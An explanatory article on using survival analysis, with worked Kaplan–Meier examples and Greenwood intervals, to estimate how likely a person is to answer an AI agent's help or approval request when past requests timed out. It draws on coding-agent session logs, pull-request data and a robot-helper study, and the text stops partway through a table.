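# Estimating the chance that a human will answer an agent's request when many past requests timed out

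## What a record of requests and timeouts contains

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Sometimes it reaches a step that it cannot or should not take alone, for example because the instructions are incomplete or the next action would delete files or spend money. It can then make a help request, sending a person a question or a request for approval and waiting for the reply. If the agent stops waiting before a reply arrives, the request ends in a timeout.

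An agent that could forecast the chance of a reply would be better able to decide whether to ask, how long to wait and what to do in the meantime. The obvious basis for this forecast is the agent's own record of past requests, but that record is incomplete. After a timeout, the agent usually doesn't learn whether the reply would have come a minute later, the next morning or not at all.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for waiting times that are only partly observed. It grew out of equipment testing and medical follow-up, the two fields Kaplan and Meier (1958) named when they introduced its best-known estimate in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. An unanswered request is like the record of a patient who leaves a study before any relapse. In both cases, the event had not happened when observation stopped, and nobody knows whether or when it happened later.

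No published study appears to apply the full method to an agent's own help requests, so the evidence comes from related settings such as coding-agent logs, messaging and advertising.

### The life of a help request

A request is pending from the time the agent sends it until something closes it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this process for several agents that share one person. In the model, an agent with a pending request can continue work that does not depend on the answer, or search existing records for the answer. The request closes when the person answers it, or when the agent finds the answer and withdraws the request. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one request in each. Deployed systems often add a timeout, which the model does not include.

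One plausible reason for late replies is that the person is dividing their attention among several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, counted how many agents each user had working at once during the week before June 11, 2026. Among users at OpenAI, only 10.7% ran one at a time throughout the week, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point. Running many agents at once was still rare outside the company.

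Requests also differ in what the person must do to answer them. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for messages from agents to people. A permission request halts the agent until someone allows or denies an action, a clarification asks for a choice between options, and a solicitation asks for missing material such as a file. The format also includes notifications, which should stay out of a log of help requests because they need no answer. Liang and colleagues assume that people take minutes to hours to respond, but they tried the format in a single simulated scenario and measured no reply times.

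How long an agent waits is a design choice. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an unanswered question can lapse after 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, or stay open until someone answers. Anthropic's *settings reference* gives the last as the default. *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a guide from Temporal, whose software runs long-lived programs, describes an agent that can wait hours, days or indefinitely. Even without a timeout, the record is incomplete if a request is still open when someone analyses the log, because it shows only how long the request has gone unanswered so far.

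### Fields worth logging

Amazon's cloud-computing business publishes advice on recording approvals for audit. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends capturing the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation under review, the decision, and any escalation to someone else. Forecasting needs a little more than auditing does. A useful entry would hold:

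- the time sent, with the responder's time zone
- the responder, and the channel that carried the request
- the kind of request and its urgency
- the planned timeout
- the time at which the request ended
- the manner of ending: reply, timeout, withdrawal, dismissal or lost connection
- any reply that arrived after the timeout, with its time

The urgency label should be recorded when the agent sends the request. A label added later may reflect how long the reply took, which is not known when the forecast is made.

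The planned timeout and the actual end need separate fields because they can differ. In Agno, a framework for building agents, a developer can set a limit of 300 seconds, but Agno's *Timeout* explains that no background timer runs and that the software checks the limit only when the program resumes the task. If the program resumes it after forty minutes, the request expires then. Claude Code's timer counts idle time and sometimes pauses, so its setting alone also does not give the length of the wait. A forecast needs the last moment at which a reply could still have reached the agent and had not.

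A log that keeps only the outcome can also mislead. Agno lets a developer choose whether an expired request counts as approved, skipped or cancelled. If the developer chooses approved, the log will contain approvals that no person gave. Temporal's example agent cancels the action both when a person rejects it and when time runs out. When its timer expires, Claude Code submits whatever options the person had already selected, which can look like a finished answer.

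A fault in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had worse effects. Baillie (2026), in *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, reported on Cursor's forum that questions sometimes came back to the agent marked as skipped by the user when the user had not skipped them. In eight trials over about 15 hours, the false skips arrived after between 18 minutes and 3 hours 17 minutes, and an earlier one arrived after 44 seconds. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and traced it to dropped connections. The message was identical to the one for a real skip, so a log would show a refusal at 44 seconds when the user had not responded and the connection had dropped. At least once, the false skip arrived while the user was typing, and the answer never reached the agent. Staff later wrote that from version 3.10 the question stays open when the connection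 drops.

The log should have a field for late replies, because they show the full length of waits that the timeout cut short. Suppose the agent keeps listening for a day after each timeout and records every late reply at its real time. It must then also record the requests that got no reply as unanswered through the end of that day. If it records them as unanswered only up to their original timeouts, the only requests it follows past the timeout are ones that got an answer, and the forecast chance of a reply will be too high. The log should therefore also include how long the agent kept listening.

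### Censored waits, missing records and refusals

A timeout at 15 minutes shows only that no reply came within 15 minutes. Statisticians call this right censoring, which means they know only that the event had not happened when observation stopped. Bradburn, Clark and colleagues (2003) write in *Survival Analysis Part II* that for such patients in medical studies, researchers know only a lower limit on the time to the event. Kaplan and Meier called the event a "death" and the end of observation a "loss", and noted that a loss may be accidental or may follow from a decision to stop observing. Cursor's dropped connections were accidental losses, while an ordinary timeout follows from a decision to stop waiting.

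A censored wait differs from a missing record because it still gives a lower limit on the reply time. If the logging software crashes and leaves no trace of how long a request stayed open, the analyst has no such limit. The two are easy to confuse because the reply time is blank in both cases. According to *DeepSurv*, a paper on predicting survival with neural networks, standard regression methods treat censored entries as missing data, and discarding them can bias the model.

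A refusal counts as a reply, so someone who denies permission after three minutes has answered after three minutes. If people sometimes refuse, the chance of a reply is therefore higher than the chance of a yes. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, distinguishes between accept, decline and cancel. Accept and decline both count as replies here. Cancel is harder to classify because it covers both a person pressing Escape and a browser failing to load the question. A person who pressed Escape probably saw the request and closed it without answering, whereas a failed page may mean that nobody saw it. A log for forecasting should record these cases separately. Dismissals and withdrawals can be competing endings, which are events other than a reply that close a request for good, and they should be treated differently from timeouts.

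### The survival function, the hazard and the risk set

Let T be the number of minutes from sending a request to the reply, supposing that the request stays open long enough. For a request that would never get a reply, T is infinite. Let C be the number of minutes from sending to the point where observation stops. The log contains only whichever is shorter,

X = min(T, C),

together with a marker δ that equals 1 if X is a reply time and 0 if the wait is censored. An entry of (8, 1) means a reply after 8 minutes, and (8, 0) means 8 minutes of silence and then a timeout.

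The survival function is the chance that a request is still unanswered t minutes after the agent sent it:

S(t) = P(T > t).

The chance of a reply by time t is 1 − S(t). The function S(t) starts at 1 and never rises. If some requests would stay unanswered however long the agent waited, S(t) levels off above zero at the proportion of such requests, called the never-answered share. The definition of S(t) does not include C, so doubling every timeout changes what the log contains but leaves S(t) the same as long as people answer as they did before.

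The hazard is the rate at which replies arrive at a given moment among requests still unanswered then:

h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero.

If a request is still unanswered after t minutes, the chance of a reply in the next Δ minutes is roughly h(t) × Δ when Δ is small. For example, a hazard of 0.05 per minute at ten minutes means that a request still unanswered at that point has about a 5% chance of a reply in the next minute. The hazard and the survival function can each be calculated from the other, since S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard accumulated from 0 to t.

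The hazard can be constant or change over time. In the model by Wang and colleagues, the person is available with the same probability a in every period, regardless of the past. If a lone question is answered at the first opportunity, the chance that it is still unanswered after k periods is (1 − a)^k, and a long silence does not change the chance of an answer in the next period. In practice, the hazard often varies. Someone at their desk may answer almost at once, so ten minutes of silence suggest they have gone to lunch, and the hazard falls as the silence continues.

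To estimate the hazard at time t in the wait, the analyst counts the requests in the log that were still open and under observation just before t. These requests form the risk set. A request leaves the risk set when it gets a reply or times out, and one that has timed out counts as neither answered nor unanswered at later times. If the risk set at ten minutes has 40 requests, and two get replies in the following minute while none times out, the estimated hazard is 2/40, or 5% per minute. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t) from fractions like this one.

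### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

"Will someone answer?" can mean several things, each with its own formula. In the table, S(∞) is the value the survival function approaches over time, which is the share of requests that are never answered.

| Forecast | Formula | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| A reply within t minutes of sending | 1 − S(t) | Before sending, to decide whether to ask and what timeout to set |
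| A reply in the next u minutes, after s minutes of silence | 1 − S(s + u) / S(s) | During the wait, to decide whether to go on waiting |
| Any reply ever | 1 − S(∞) | Before sending, to judge whether this person is worth asking at all |

A share S(s) of all requests are still unanswered after s minutes, and a share S(s) − S(s + u) get a reply in the next u minutes. Dividing the second share by the first gives the chance that a request still unanswered after s minutes will get a reply in the next u minutes.

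If a responder has S(10) = 0.50, S(15) = 0.45 and S(∞) = 0.30, then when the agent sends a request, it has a 55% chance of getting a reply within 15 minutes and a 70% chance of ever getting one. After ten minutes without a reply, the chance of one in the next five minutes is 1 − 0.45/0.50, or 10%. An agent that still relied on the 55% would greatly overestimate the value of staying idle for those five minutes. The chance of an eventual reply also falls, from 70% to 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 40%.

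### A ten-request log

The following log is invented and small enough to work through by hand. Times are in minutes after the agent sent the request, and the rows are sorted from the shortest wait to the longest.

| Request | Wait, X | Ending | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Reply | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | Reply | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | Timeout | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | Reply | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | Timeout | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | Reply | 1 |
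| 7 | 15 | Timeout | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | Reply | 1 |
| 9 | 30 | Timeout | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | Timeout | 0 |

Every request reached its responder, the agent withdrew none of them, and no late replies were found. Each timeout is therefore a case of right censoring. The answer to request 3 might have come at six minutes, two days later, or never.

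## Why averaging the record gives wrong answers

Averaging is the simplest way to turn the ten-request log into a forecast, but it gives wrong answers here. The mean reply time, the share of requests that got a reply, and that same share after dropping requests with unclear outcomes are each off in a predictable direction.

### Average reply times come out too short

The five answered requests took 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20 minutes, with a mean of 9 minutes and a median of 7. After allowing for the timeouts, the estimated median wait is 20 minutes, the earliest time by which at least half of all requests would have had a reply. This and the other corrected figures here come from the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

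The answered requests are a biased sample because slow replies are less likely to be included. A 4-minute reply is logged under any longer timeout, but a 20-minute reply is logged only if the agent waited that long, and three of the ten requests timed out before 20 minutes. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* (Prince, Bommert and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in medical data. The longer a patient's time to the event, the more likely observation is to stop first, so a sample that leaves out these censored patients contains too many short times.

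Including the timeouts at their recorded lengths helps only a little. The mean of all ten waits is 13.5 minutes and the median is 11, and both are still too low because the wait recorded for a timeout is only a lower limit on the reply time. Both figures measure how long the agent waited, which depends partly on its own settings.

No correction can recover the true mean from this log. If even a small share of requests would never get a reply, their reply times are infinite, and so is the mean. The median is still finite as long as at least half of the requests would eventually get a reply.

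An agent that used the mean to set its timeouts could make the error worse, because the average would keep falling even if people answered exactly as before. Suppose the average was 9 minutes and the agent set its timeout to match. The corrected chance of a reply within that time is only 31%. If the same ten requests were repeated, the log would contain only the replies at 2, 4 and 7 minutes, with a mean of 4.3. If the agent then cut its timeout to 4.3 minutes, it would record only the replies at 2 and 4 minutes, with a mean of 3.

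### The share answered can come out too low or too high

Now suppose the agent wants the chance of a reply within 20 minutes. Five of the ten requests got a reply in that time, so counting every timeout as a "no" gives 50%. The corrected figure is higher, at 63%, because requests 3, 5 and 7 timed out after 5, 10 and 15 minutes, and some of them might have had a reply by minute 20 if the agent had waited.

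Medical researchers faced the same choice with patients whose follow-up ended early. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, a history of the method, points out that assuming these patients lived until the end of the study makes the survival estimate too high. Similarly, assuming that timed-out help requests would have stayed unanswered makes the estimated chance of a reply too low.

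Nobody knows whether the three requests would have been answered within 20 minutes, but dropping them makes the estimate too high. It leaves five replies to seven requests, or 71%, because only unanswered requests are removed. Had request 3 received a reply at minute 4, it would have been kept and counted as a success.

The table gives the results for several waiting times.

| Reply within | Timeouts counted as "no" | Early timeouts dropped | Corrected |
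|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 minutes | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| 12 minutes | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 71% | 63% |

At 4 minutes the methods agree because no request had timed out by then. Kaplan and Meier note that their estimate reduces to the ordinary proportion when there are no losses before the time being estimated. An agent that gives every request the same timeout can therefore use the share of requests answered as its forecast for a wait of that length. The methods differ more as more requests time out before the time being forecast.

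Ten requests are too few to separate a bias from bad luck, so consider 200. Suppose that people answer 40% of requests within 10 minutes and 60% within 20, and that the agent gives half of its requests a 10-minute timeout and the other half a 20-minute one. If the results match these rates exactly, the log looks like this:

| Timeout | Requests | Replies | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | 40 | 60 |
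| 20 minutes | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The true chance of a reply within 20 minutes is 60%. Counting timeouts as "no" gives 100 replies out of 200 requests, or 50%. Dropping the 60 early timeouts gives 100 out of 140, or 71%. A log of 200,000 requests in the same proportions would give the same two wrong answers, so more data does not help.

In the notation of reply time T and censoring time C, counting timeouts as "no" estimates

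P(T ≤ t and T ≤ C),

the chance that a reply comes both by time t and before the agent gives up. This can never exceed P(T ≤ t), the chance the agent wants to know. Dropping early timeouts estimates

P(T ≤ t and T ≤ C) / [P(T ≤ t and T ≤ C) + P(T > t and C ≥ t)].

The numerator includes quick replies to requests with short timeouts. The second term in the denominator includes only requests that the agent waited on until t without getting a reply. If timeouts are unrelated to how quickly people answer, this ratio is never below P(T ≤ t), and it is higher whenever some requests time out before t.

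Kaplan and Meier gave an example in which the error is much larger. A laboratory tests 100 items for two years and 1,000 for only one. In the smaller batch, 70 items fail in the first year and 15 in the second, so 15 last the full two years. In the larger batch, 750 fail and 250 are still working when their year ends. Someone who ignored those 250 would count the larger batch's failures but none of its survivors, and would estimate the share lasting two years as 15/850, or 1.8%. Kaplan and Meier called this "an absurd result", since the smaller batch alone gives 15%.

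### When requests can safely be dropped

Dropping requests is valid if the agent chooses which ones to keep by their planned timeouts and ignores how they ended. To estimate the chance of a reply within 20 minutes, it keeps every request it had planned to leave open for at least 20 minutes, answered or not. In the 200-request example, it keeps the second hundred, which got 60 replies, so the estimate is the correct 60%.

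Kaplan and Meier call this the reduced-sample estimate. It requires a known limit of observation for every item, including items that failed before their limit. For help requests, the log must therefore contain each request's planned timeout, even if the human replied after two minutes.

The ten-request log doesn't record planned timeouts, but suppose they were 5 minutes for request 1, 15 minutes for request 2, and 30 minutes for requests 4, 6 and 8. Requests 9 and 10 ran for 30 minutes, so they also qualify. Three of the five qualifying requests got a reply within 20 minutes, which gives an estimate of 60%. Requests 1 and 2 must be excluded even though people answered them, because the agent would have dropped them if no one had replied.

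Discarding half of the log shrinks the sample and loses information about the first 5, 10 or 15 minutes of waiting. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses that information and usually has a slightly smaller sampling error. Prince and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to give more weight to the requests that remain informative. In the 200-request example, only half of the requests were still under observation after minute 10, so each of the 20 replies that came after that point counts twice. The 80 earlier replies count once, so the weighted total is 120 out of 200, or 60% again.

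These methods also require the planned timeouts to be unrelated to how fast people reply. If an agent allows more time for people it expects to be slow, most requests with long timeouts will have gone to slow people, and the estimate will be too low for everyone else.

A similar error can arise when an agent makes a separate estimate for each responder and then averages them. Kaplan and Meier considered the extreme case, in which each item is treated as a sample of its own. A lone request that timed out at 10 minutes gives no estimate for minute 20, so it drops out of the average. The bias is likely to be smaller with two or three requests per responder, but it remains. Adding up the counts across responders before calculating a proportion avoids it.

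### A robot that learned how often people answer

Robotics researchers have used the plain share of requests answered to forecast human help. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) considered a robot that becomes unsure of its position in an office building and can ask someone in a nearby office where it is. They defined availability as the probability that the person gives any answer, right or wrong. If the robot times out while waiting, it records a null observation, just as it does when nobody is there.

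The robot keeps an estimate α of each person's availability and updates it after every question. If it gets an answer, the new estimate is

(1 − b/t) × α + b/t,

and if it gets none, the new estimate is

(1 − b/t) × α.

Here t is a running count, and b is the probability the robot assigns to being at that person's office. If the robot is certain it is there, so that b is 1, and t counts the questions put to that person, the rule gives the share answered. Suppose someone has answered three questions out of four, so α is 75%, and the fifth times out. The new estimate is (1 − 1/5) × 75%, or 60%, which is three out of five.

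When the robot is unsure where it is, it divides each unanswered request among all the offices where it might be. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that some of the requests ignored by a person who never answers will then count against a person who always does, and the estimates may not converge to the true values. An agent that posts questions in a shared channel would have a similar problem if it did not know who had been there to see them.

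Rosenthal and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with two helpers, whose true availabilities were 70% and 40%. The robot's estimates for both started at zero and were 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs.

The result shows that averaging works when availability is a single fixed number. The simulated helpers answered with set probabilities, so there were no reply times for a timeout to cut short. With real people, the robot would be learning 1 − S(c), the chance of a reply within its timeout c. If people answer 40% of requests within one minute and 70% within five, a robot that waits one minute learns an availability of 40%, and a robot that waits five minutes learns 70%. Neither figure applies to a different timeout, and the paper does not specify how long its robot would wait. If the robot varies its timeouts, the average mixes the chances of a reply within each one, as the 50% from the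 ten-request log does.

The share answered is still useful for comparing people if the agent gives them all the same timeout. Rosenthal and colleagues used availability this way to plan a route through their own building. The route was longer than the shortest one but passed more people who were likely to help. Their model assigned no penalty to an unanswered question because it had not bothered anyone. But an agent that sits idle while it waits loses time, so it needs to know how the chance of a reply grows with the length of the wait.

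The simulation also shows how an agent's choices can leave gaps in its record. Both estimates started at zero, so never asking appeared to be the best plan, and a robot that always followed its current best plan learned very slowly. The robot therefore sometimes acted at random. In the printed algorithm, it does so on run t if a random number is greater than 1/t. If that number lies between 0 and 1, the robot would be acting at random 99% of the time by the hundredth run. This does not fit the results, in which the learning robot earned an average reward of 3.02, compared with −0.22 for one that only explored. The inequality is probably printed the wrong way round, and exploration was meant to become rarer as the robot learned.

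A robot that never explored earned more on average, 4.74, but its results depended heavily on which path it happened to take first. An agent that stops asking someone after a few early timeouts runs the same risk, because it gets no more evidence that could correct a low estimate.

### Waiting times in coding-agent sessions

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) contains logs of real human delays from 4,265 sessions, in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now covers a larger set of sessions and gives a median wait for a human of about 86 seconds. About 90% of waits ended within 15 minutes and 99% within about 11 hours, and one developer resumed a session after roughly 31 days.

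TraceLab measures a wait as the gap between a developer's message and the event before it in the session. A silence with no message after it produces no wait, so the last silence of every session is missing. The median session in the paper has only one request from the developer and therefore contributes no waits. An agent's designer who treated these waits as reply times and used them to set timeouts would be leaving out the silences that no message ended.

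The paper's figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Developers' messages restarted the agent about 34,000 times within a session, which is close to the number of completed waits. Each of the 4,265 sessions also ended in a final silence, and these made up about one in nine of all silences. In that earlier set of sessions, 90% of completed waits ended within 20.6 minutes. If every final silence lasted longer than that, about 80% of all silences ended within 20.6 minutes.

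Many sessions end because the agent has finished the work and the developer has nothing more to ask, so counting every final silence as an unanswered request would be the opposite mistake. A forecasting log would need to separate these sessions from those in which the agent was waiting for an answer and the developer never came back.

The completed waits also include some that didn't end in a reply to a request, because any next message counts. A developer who reads the agent's work, has lunch and returns with a new task adds a long wait, even though the agent had asked nothing. A message typed while the agent is still working adds a short one. Some real help requests are left out because Zhu and colleagues count the waits for answers to Claude Code's questions as tool calls, reporting only that they can take minutes. They also suspect that waits for permission account for some of the longest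 delays around Codex's commands.

Even among completed waits, the mean is misleading. In the paper it is 46.7 minutes, over thirty times the median of 1.4 minutes. On the website, waits of more than an hour account for roughly 90% of all idle time. An agent with a one-hour timeout would have recorded none of those waits as replies, so it would have calculated a far lower mean reply time for the same developers.

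The website's comparisons between the two coding agents contradict each other, so only its overall figures are safe to use. In one chart, the median wait is 120 seconds for Claude Code and 59 seconds for Codex, but according to the description of another chart, Codex users take longer throughout.

### First comments on pull requests

On GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, a coding agent can propose a change by opening a pull request. Someone with authority over the project then decides whether to merge the change. The delay before a person first comments resembles a reply time, although not every pull request contains a question.

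Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. They calculated the median time to the first comment from the 7,408 (22%) that received feedback. This median describes how quickly people commented when they did comment, so it cannot forecast the wait for a new pull request. The full set has no observed median because fewer than half of the pull requests received a comment.

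Many of the other 26,188 pull requests were merged, not ignored. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) gives the number of pull requests from each agent in the same collection. Combining these counts with the merge rates that Watanabe and colleagues report gives a total of about 24,000 merged pull requests. Since only 7,408 had any feedback, at least 16,600 must have been merged without a comment from a person. Merging was a competing ending for these pull requests because it closed them before anyone needed to comment.

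Many of these merges happened too quickly for a discussion. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that, among merged pull requests with no review or comment, 80% were merged within six minutes. Those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Bots made some of the fast merges, but the records do not show which ones. Merging without review is also common for code that people write. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share merged without human review, averaged across projects, was 34.5% for agents' pull requests and 30.5% for people's.

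What counts as a reply also affects the average. Watanabe and colleagues removed 52,123 records from bot accounts, which was necessary to measure human responses. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the same 33,596 pull requests and found that AI agents were the only reviewers for 59% of those that had a review. Watanabe and colleagues also removed 13,781 records that were blank or had missing values. Some of these may have been approvals that a person gave without writing anything, which an agent waiting for permission would count as replies.

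The same study also reports a median that leaves out far fewer cases. Watanabe and colleagues calculated the median time until a pull request was merged or closed from the 31,284 that had finished, omitting the 2,312 that were still open. This makes the median too short, but probably not by much. Even if every open pull request took longer than the median, the median for the whole set would be at about the 54th percentile of the finished ones. The median time to a first comment leaves out 78% of the pull requests, so a small adjustment can't correct it.

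Leaving out the unanswered cases can also distort comparisons. In the study, pull requests from Codex and Devin, another coding agent, received little feedback, but it came quickly, so they would rank well by time to first comment. The same could happen when an agent compares people it might ask. Someone who answers one request in five, always within two minutes, has a better average reply time than someone who answers every request within ten minutes. If the agent can wait ten minutes, the second person is a much better choice.

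## The Kaplan–Meier estimate, step by step

The Kaplan–Meier estimate divides a wait into stretches. For each stretch, it calculates the share of requests open at its start that were still unanswered at its end, then multiplies these shares together. A request that timed out after 10 minutes counts in every stretch up to minute 10 and in none after it.

The 200-request example, with timeouts of 10 and 20 minutes, needs only two stretches. All 200 requests were open for the first 10 minutes, and 120 of them, or 60%, got no reply. Sixty of those 120 then timed out. Of the 60 that stayed open, 40, or 67%, were still unanswered at minute 20. The estimated share unanswered after 20 minutes is therefore 60% × 67% = 40%, so the estimated chance of a reply within 20 minutes is 60%, which matches the true figure.

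Kaplan and Meier did the same calculation for their laboratory example. Of the 1,100 items, 280 (25.5%) lasted the first year. Thirty items went on to a second year, and 15 of them (50%) lasted it. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 12.7% chance of lasting both years. The smaller batch alone gave 15%, but it had done slightly better than the larger one in the first year, and the combined estimate uses both batches. Unlike the reduced-sample estimate, this calculation doesn't need the planned timeout of a request that got a reply.

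### The product formula

Let t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on be the waiting times at which replies arrived, in increasing order. A request still unanswered after t₂ must also have been unanswered after t₁, so

P(T > t₂) = P(T > t₁) × P(T > t₂ | T > t₁).

The same step works for t₃, t₄ and every later reply time, so the survival function is a product of conditional chances. Each is the chance that a request with no reply before a given stretch of the wait also gets none during it.

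Each conditional chance is easy to estimate. If nⱼ requests are in the risk set just before tⱼ, and dⱼ of them get a reply at tⱼ, the share left unanswered is (nⱼ − dⱼ)/nⱼ. Multiplying the shares gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), over all reply times tⱼ ≤ t.

A timeout adds no factor of its own to the product, but it makes the later risk sets smaller, so each later reply has more influence on the estimate.

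Kaplan and Meier called this the product-limit estimate because older actuarial methods approach it as their time intervals shrink. They also proved that, of all possible survival functions, it makes the observed log most probable. The proof doesn't restrict the function's shape, so the agent doesn't have to assume that replies arrive at a constant rate or follow any other pattern. According to *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, they had worked on the problem separately as graduate students under the statistician John Tukey, and a journal editor advised them to merge their manuscripts. In their paper, they credited the basic idea to Böhmer, whose 1912 proposal later writers had overlooked.

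### The estimate for the ten-request log

The ten-request log has five replies, so the calculation has five rows.

| Reply time (minutes) | Risk set | Share left unanswered | S(t) | Chance of a reply by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 4 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.800 | 20% |
| 7 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.686 | 31% |
| 12 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.549 | 45% |
| 20 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.366 | 63% |

The risk set falls from 9 to 7 between the second and third rows because request 2 got its reply at minute 4 and request 3 timed out at minute 5. By minute 20, only requests 8, 9 and 10 are left. The reply at minute 2 lowers S(t) by 10 percentage points, and the reply at minute 20 lowers it by 18.

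The curve drops at each reply time and stays flat in between. At 11 minutes it is still 0.686, the value it reached at 7 minutes. The forecast rises from 45% for a 19-minute wait to 63% for a 20-minute wait. The jump is this large because the log is small, not because the twentieth minute is special, and the next ten requests would put the drops at other times.

### Where the weight of a timed-out request goes

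*The Two Sample Problem with Censored Data* (Efron, 1967) describes another way to reach the same numbers. Each request starts with a weight of 1. When a request times out, its weight is split equally among all the requests with longer waits.

| Timeout | Weight passed on | Requests sharing it | New weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 3, at 5 minutes | 1.00 | 7 | 1.14 |
| Request 5, at 10 minutes | 1.14 | 5 | 1.37 |
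| Request 7, at 15 minutes | 1.37 | 3 | 1.83 |

The five replies then have weights of 1, 1, 1.14, 1.37 and 1.83. These weights add up to 6.34 out of 10, which is the 63% in the previous table. Request 8 counts for almost two requests because it also carries part of the weight of the three that timed out before it.

Efron also showed that the curve is consistent with the chances it implies for requests that timed out. Requests 9 and 10 were known to be unanswered after 20 minutes. Request 3 was unanswered when it timed out at 5 minutes, where S is 0.800, so its estimated chance of remaining unanswered past minute 20 is 0.366/0.800 = 46%. The same calculation gives 53% for request 5 and 67% for request 7. The expected number of unanswered requests is therefore 2 + 0.46 + 0.53 + 0.67 = 3.66 out of ten, which matches S(20) = 0.366. Efron proved that no other curve has this property.

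His version treats the longest wait in the log as if it had ended in a reply, even if it timed out. For this log, S(t) would drop to zero at 30 minutes, and an agent would predict that any request left open that long is certain to get a reply. An agent should instead follow Kaplan and Meier, who leave the curve undefined after a final timeout and say only that it lies between zero and its last value.

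### Forecasts before and during the wait

According to the table, an agent about to send a request has a 63% chance of getting a reply within 20 minutes. S(t) first drops below 0.5 at minute 20, so the median wait is 20 minutes.

Once the agent has waited 10 minutes without a reply, the chance of one in the next 10 is

1 − S(20)/S(10) = 1 − 0.366/0.686 = 47%.

The factors for the replies at 2, 4 and 7 minutes appear in both S(20) and S(10), so they cancel. This leaves 1 − (4/5 × 2/3), which depends only on the five requests that were still open after minute 10. Ignoring the quick replies makes sense because the current request has already gone 10 minutes without a reply.

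The chance of a reply in the first 10 minutes was only 31%, compared with 47% in the next 10 minutes for requests still unanswered. The 47% rests on two replies, which are too few to show that a reply becomes more likely after 10 minutes of silence, though that could happen if people finish what they are doing before they look at their messages.

### The average wait with a cap

The mean waiting time equals the area under the survival curve. In the ten-request log, the curve ends at 30 minutes, with an estimated 37% of requests still unanswered. The rest of the area depends on what happens after that, so we can't calculate an ordinary mean from the log alone.

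Kaplan and Meier recommended an alternative from the statistician Irwin, a mean limited to a chosen time. For a limit of 30 minutes, each request counts for its reply time or for 30 minutes, whichever is shorter. The area is the sum of the widths of the steps multiplied by their heights:

2 × 1 + 2 × 0.900 + 3 × 0.800 + 5 × 0.686 + 8 × 0.549 + 10 × 0.366 = 17.7 minutes.

This capped mean is also the average time an agent would spend waiting if it gave every request a 30-minute timeout. Repeating the calculation for shorter timeouts gives the average wait for each one and how often a reply would arrive in time.

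| Timeout | Chance of a reply | Average time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 31% | 6.2 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 45% | 9.6 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 14.0 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 17.7 minutes |

Raising the limit from 20 to 30 minutes adds 3.7 minutes to the average wait and no replies. But only two requests were open during those last 10 minutes, so this is weak evidence that replies stop at minute 20. Kaplan and Meier advised reporting S(t) at the limit with the capped mean, because a mean of 17.7 minutes has a different meaning if 37% of requests are still unanswered than if almost all have been answered.

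### How uncertain the curve is

The usual measure of uncertainty is Greenwood's formula, which the British statistician Major Greenwood worked out in 1926 for a study of cancer. The idea is that the relative errors of the factors build up as the analyst multiplies them. The share left unanswered at tⱼ is an ordinary proportion, and its squared relative error is about dⱼ/(nⱼ(nⱼ − dⱼ)). Adding these terms gives

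G(t) = Σ dⱼ/(nⱼ(nⱼ − dⱼ)), over all reply times tⱼ ≤ t,

and the standard error of S(t) is S(t) × √G(t). At 20 minutes in the ten-request log,

G = 1/90 + 1/72 + 1/42 + 1/20 + 1/6 = 0.265,

so the standard error is 0.366 × √0.265 = 0.19.

The plain 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from −0.004 to 0.735, and a negative chance of silence is impossible. The log-log interval avoids the problem by working with log(−log S), which can take any value, and converting the limits back to the scale of S. Its limits are

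S^a and S^(1/a), where a = exp(1.96 × √G / |ln S|).

With a = 2.73, the interval for S(20) is 0.06 to 0.69, so the chance of a reply within 20 minutes is between 31% and 94%.

The choice of interval matters in a log this small. The standard survival software for the programming language R uses a different default, based on log S. For the ten-request log, that method gives an upper limit for S slightly above 1, which the software reduces to 1, so the chance of a reply would be between 0% and 87%. A lower limit of 0% makes no sense when five of the ten requests got replies. In the software's guide, *The survival package*, Therneau finds every common method except the plain one acceptable and says a review of the research might slightly favour log-log. Statistical packages have different defaults, as *Simple imputation method for meta-analysis of survival rates when precision information is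 missing* points out, so an agent's designer should choose the method explicitly.

The next table gives log-log intervals for the whole curve.

| Reply within | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
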